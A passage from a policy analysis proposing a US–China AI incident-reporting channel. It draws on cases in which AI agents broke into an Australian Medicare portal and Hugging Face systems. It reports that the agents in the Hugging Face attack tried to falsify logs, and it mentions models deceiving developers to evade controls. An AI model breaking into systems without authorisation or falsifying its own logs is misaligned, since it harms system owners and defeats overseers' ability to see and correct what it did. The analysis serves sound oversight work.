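| Serious harm? | No. Australian officials rated the impact as low | Yes. Agents broke into internal systems over three days |
| Unintended or unexplained? | Yes | Yes |
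| Effects in the other country? | Yes | Yes |
| Could it look like a deliberate attack? | Yes, if Australia had noticed it | Yes, at least until OpenAI identified its agents |
| First possible call from the affected government | 11 September, when Services Australia read the email | 16 July at the latest |
| First possible call from Washington | 12 August, if OpenAI had reported it that day | About 20 July |

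Both incidents would have required a notice. The Medicare case meets the test with three yes answers, even though Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A trigger based on harm would not have covered it, and neither would the definition that Karson and Koh suggest, which requires danger to life or property that calls for "an urgent large-scale response". Triolo's threshold of unauthorised access would have covered it.

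The channel should cover even an incident this minor, though there is a reasonable case for leaving it out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained publicly about the delay, and *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. If an American ally reacted like this, Beijing would hardly have been calmer about an American program inside one of its ministries. A short message between technical offices would have been enough to report the incident.

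The Hugging Face case shows why the affected side must be able to call first. In the Chinese version, Beijing would have known about the attack at least four days before Washington could explain it. A channel used only to report on a country's own models would have been useless during those days. Beijing would have needed a way to ask whether Washington knew anything about the attack without accusing anyone.

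A hotline could have saved only a small part of the time lost in Australia. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and nine more days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. A direct line to an Australian duty officer might have removed most of the nine days, and a legal duty on OpenAI to report promptly might have removed most of the 29. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or by Services Australia, could have shortened the first 54. Gomez and Machado similarly write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that thresholds work only if it is clear who has which data at each stage.

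### What to exclude

Karson and Koh propose using other channels for attacks that are clearly hostile and attributed to a state. Accusing a state of an attack invites a denial, and officials who expect accusations will be slow to answer. The 1986 nuclear convention similarly made notice of weapons accidents voluntary. Governments could accept a duty to report accidents at power stations without exposing their arsenals to scrutiny, and all five recognised nuclear-weapon states said they would report weapons accidents anyway. The United States and China could likewise expect each other to report civilian AI incidents and leave the reporting of military ones voluntary.

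The nuclear comparison fails because AI incidents are harder to attribute. Officials can tell a reactor accident from a warhead accident because the two involve different objects, but after an intrusion by an AI agent, they often have to establish first whether it was an accident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". If the exclusion applied whenever an official suspected a state, it would close the channel when the governments needed it to give that assurance.

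The 1971 US–Soviet agreement has a better rule, which requires each side to tell the other at once about any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Under similar wording, the AI exclusion would begin only when a government formally attributed the event to a state. That would let the technical offices keep exchanging information needed to contain the damage while diplomats argued about blame.

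Attribution caused trouble on the cyber hotline that the United States and Russia agreed to set up in June 2013. In late October 2016, the Obama administration reportedly used it to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. The administration was making an accusation rather than asking about an unexplained event. Russia received the message but kept denying responsibility. A channel can carry such a warning, but using it this way regularly would make it part of the dispute.

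The parties should also exclude trade and technology complaints, such as the disputes over chip controls and the copying of American models. A commentary by Chinese state television before the September talks called for distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from technological competition, and the Center for American Progress treats that distinction as the right starting point. The channel would still cover stolen model files that a criminal gang might use, whoever built the model.

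Slow-moving problems don't suit an urgent channel either. A commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre, suggests organising the wider dialogue around misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. Misuse and malfunction can occur as single events that justify a call, while systemic risks, such as widespread dependence on a few models, are better discussed at a meeting.

It is harder to decide where states should report near misses. Huxiu relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 an AI chatbot helped lead American military analysts to the wrong conclusion that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship before a senior analyst rejected the finding. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. The case would satisfy at least three of the four questions, but no military is likely to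 volunteer such an embarrassing mistake within a day. Militaries would be more likely to disclose near misses at a yearly review that did not name the units involved.

### Civilian or military hosts

Each government has several agencies that could run the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine on the American side, including the Treasury, the State Department and the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for this kind of diplomacy. China has a similar problem, with the internet regulator, several ministries and the army all involved.

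Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department and China's Foreign Ministry host the channel. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact with AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge in Washington. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, would do so in Beijing. They prefer civilian hosts because political quarrels are especially likely to interrupt military contacts.

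China's record only partly supports that preference. In reprisal for Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, China halted civilian talks as well as military ones, so a civilian office may be only a little safer.

The stronger argument for civilian hosts is that they can reach the companies. In a naval encounter, the captain who saw what happened works for the government making the call, but in an AI incident a private firm usually has the facts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response, and that government agencies join in serious cases. The host therefore needs a contact at each major laboratory who will answer at any hour.

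Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI incidents to the existing defence channels, whereas Ruhl would cover civilian and military AI together. His approach makes sense because an official making a call may not know whether a malfunctioning system is civilian or military. The two designs can coexist if every office accepts any message and passes it to the right one.

Several offices can share the work, as they did under the 2013 US–Russia arrangement. The two countries' computer emergency teams exchanged technical information about malicious software, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carried questions about serious cyber incidents, and a separate voice line connected the White House cyber coordinator with a deputy head of Russia's Security Council. The American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry, so the two countries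 don't need to use equivalent ministries. Karson and Koh also cite the State Department's experience with the American centre.

The analogy is weaker on technical trust. The nuclear centres mostly exchange fixed-format notices about weapons that each government owns and has counted. American and Chinese AI officials would have to describe privately owned systems that neither government fully understands, so they would need engineers on call as well as translators.

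### What companies must tell their governments

Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh agree that such systems are underdeveloped but would not wait for them, because setting up the channel will take time. They are right not to wait, although the Australian case suggests that information sent through the channel would be out of date unless companies had a duty to report incidents.

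Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting requirements for general-purpose AI. US states have since begun to add them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

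California's definition covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach would not qualify on that ground. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That might include the Hugging Face attack, since the agents reportedly tried to falsify logs. A report on either ground would go to an office in California, which might then pass it to Washington.

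US federal arrangements for reporting AI incidents were still voluntary or incomplete in the autumn. OpenAI said in September that it was working on proposed ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company announced its own rules for disclosing incidents to the public, under which its senior safety staff decide what needs investigation. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also disclosed incidents months late, according to the article. Companies' promises to inform governments can be vague. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy that it will "aim to share" information with authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

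Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The normal limit is 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose as early warning. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

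Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* also mentions a separate duty that already applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice allows them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is debatable whether the duty covers an experimental model that a company never put on the European market, like the one in the Medicare case.

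China's rules set shorter deadlines but mostly cover other events. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to report illegal content. Under cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025, network operators must report significant incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. These rules are aimed at problems on the operator's own network, so they might not cover a laboratory whose agent broke into a foreign server while the laboratory's own network worked normally.

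None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Washington about the Medicare portal in August. A short additional reporting duty would fill the gap. Developers could have 24 hours to tell the channel's host after finding that one of their models has entered a foreign government's system, or any critical system abroad, without permission.

Companies will resist reporting incidents if a report leads straight to a fine. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both producing safety lessons and punishing those responsible. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, separate from its enforcement. An AI law could create a similar separation by barring regulators from using the report itself as evidence,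 while leaving them free to investigate the incident. Aviation is an imperfect guide because a pilot usually knows when the aircraft has hit a bird, whereas OpenAI had to search an enormous number of past runs to learn what its model had done.

### What a notice should contain

The first message should help the other government check what happened. Under the 1986 nuclear convention, a state reports the time, place and nature of an accident, its assumed cause, how it may develop and what protective measures the state has taken. For AI, Karson and Koh recommend starting from the template in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. That template is meant to help policymakers compare incidents across countries, so an urgent notice would need fewer fields.

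The following sample assumes that an American company's agent has entered a hospital's computer system in China.

1. Sent by the US duty office at 16:20 UTC on 14 March. Please confirm receipt by 17:20.
2. Between 09:10 and 11:45 UTC, a computer program opened files on a server, apparently without the owner's permission. The server seems to belong to a hospital in Wuhan.
3. The connections came from computers that a US company operates. The company states that it gave no instruction to enter the server. We have not confirmed the cause.
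4. The company disconnected those computers at 15:30 UTC. We do not know whether the program is running elsewhere.
5. We attach the network addresses and connection times so that the hospital can check its own records.
6. Please tell us whether the hospital is working normally and whether you see further activity.
7. We will write again by 04:20 UTC on 15 March, even if we have learned nothing new.
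8. These facts are provisional. This notice accepts no fault or legal responsibility, and it does not show agreement on what counts as an AI or SI incident.

The last item is modelled on the Antarctic Treaty's protection of each party's position. Calling the agent "a computer program" avoids the question of definitions. Item 3 attributes the denial to the company because the government has not checked it. The denial is cheap talk in Fearon's terms, but the hospital can compare the connection times with its own records.

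Early reports will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI said in an email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, according to Information Age. In a later statement relayed by IT-Online, the company said the model had retrieved credentials. If the time of the next update is fixed in advance, the sender can make corrections routinely, without having to explain why it is calling again.

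The notice also doesn't name the model, describe its capabilities or explain how the model got in. A detailed account of the method could help Chinese engineers judge what American agents can do, and anyone who intercepted it could use it to attack other hospitals. The hospital still needs to fix the weakness, so the company could send those details straight to the system's owner, as OpenAI did when it described a weakness to Services Australia and offered supporting evidence. That works poorly if the owner is a military or intelligence agency, which may not want a foreign company to know that the weakness is real.

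The channel also needs a rule for public statements. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did, and the security chief at Services Australia wanted to stop the company from publishing anything without mutual agreement. Requiring agreement would let either side keep an incident secret. A milder rule from the Greek–Turkish guidelines of 1988 would suit AI incidents better. It has each government contact the other before making a public statement.

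### How fast to answer

Governments need separate deadlines for reporting an incident, confirming receipt and giving a proper answer. The bilateral reporting proposal sets a limit of 48 hours from the incident. In the Medicare case, that limit would have expired 52 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, so the deadline has to run from when a company or government becomes aware of the event. This gives them an incentive not to look for incidents, but a domestic duty to monitor agents would reduce that incentive.

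The health regulations allow a government 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify WHO. Three days is too long for a software incident, because the whole Hugging Face intrusion took about that long and Ruhl imagines cases in which the two countries would have only minutes. A better rule would require each government to confirm receipt of a message within an hour, send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of an event, and send updates at least daily until it is over. If an agent is still active in the other country's systems, the government should send the notice immediately and leave blanks for any missing facts.

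A legal deadline does not guarantee an answer on time. Under the health regulations, a government has 24 hours to give an initial reply when WHO asks about a possible outbreak. WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January. A voluntary AI channel would have less legal force. At best, it can make a missing reply easy to notice by giving every message a number and a deadline for the other side to confirm it.

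A person should confirm that each message has been received, because an automatic confirmation is not enough. OpenAI's message to Australia went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, AFP reported in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times). An officer read it almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency then spent several days checking the weakness before it told Australia's signals intelligence agency, and the country's AI Safety Institute heard on the ninth day. Each government should therefore list whom its duty officer must tell within the first hour. The list should include an AI specialist, since Australian cybersecurity staff at first handled the breach as an ordinary technical fault.

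### Routine use and review

Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges so that the channel keeps working. The weekly calls between the Indian and Pakistani operations chiefs are the best precedent. American and Chinese offices could send a test message every day and exchange a short technical note every month, for example on a published software weakness. Twice a year they could practise responding to an invented incident, and in one of these exercises the first report could turn out to be false.

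The Hugging Face attack would make a good first topic. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on it and take questions. Much of the story is already public, so this briefing would reveal fewer secrets than a briefing on most other incidents. The United States would also start with an American failure, which might make it easier for Beijing to report a Chinese one later.

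Regular technical notes about AI could gradually reveal to a rival which systems a government watches and which attacks it can detect. The Indian and Pakistani officers do not face this risk in their routine exchanges because they mostly discuss firing that both armies can hear. The monthly notes should therefore use only public information, and the test messages should have no substantive content.

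The two sides also need to review how the channel performed, on the model of INCSEA's annual consultations. American and Chinese officers have kept up similar meetings under the MMCA. In Shanghai in November 2026, they reviewed a year of the encounter rules and chose topics for the 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In a review of the AI channel, the two sides could go through each notice, compare when it was sent and answered, and decide whether the four questions had caught too much or too little.

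Under the bilateral reporting proposal, developers from both countries would examine the reports together. Their engineers would understand the failures better than diplomats would, but they work for competing companies and would learn about their rivals' weak points. Government technical staff could instead read the reports first and consult each company only about its own incidents.

Evidence will be harder to judge than it was for the navies, which had both seen the encounters they discussed. The main record of what an AI agent did is usually a log on its developer's computers, which the other government can't inspect. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to falsify such records. Both sides should therefore require companies to keep a copy of agent logs where the agents can't change it, and the affected country should keep its own server records until the review is over.
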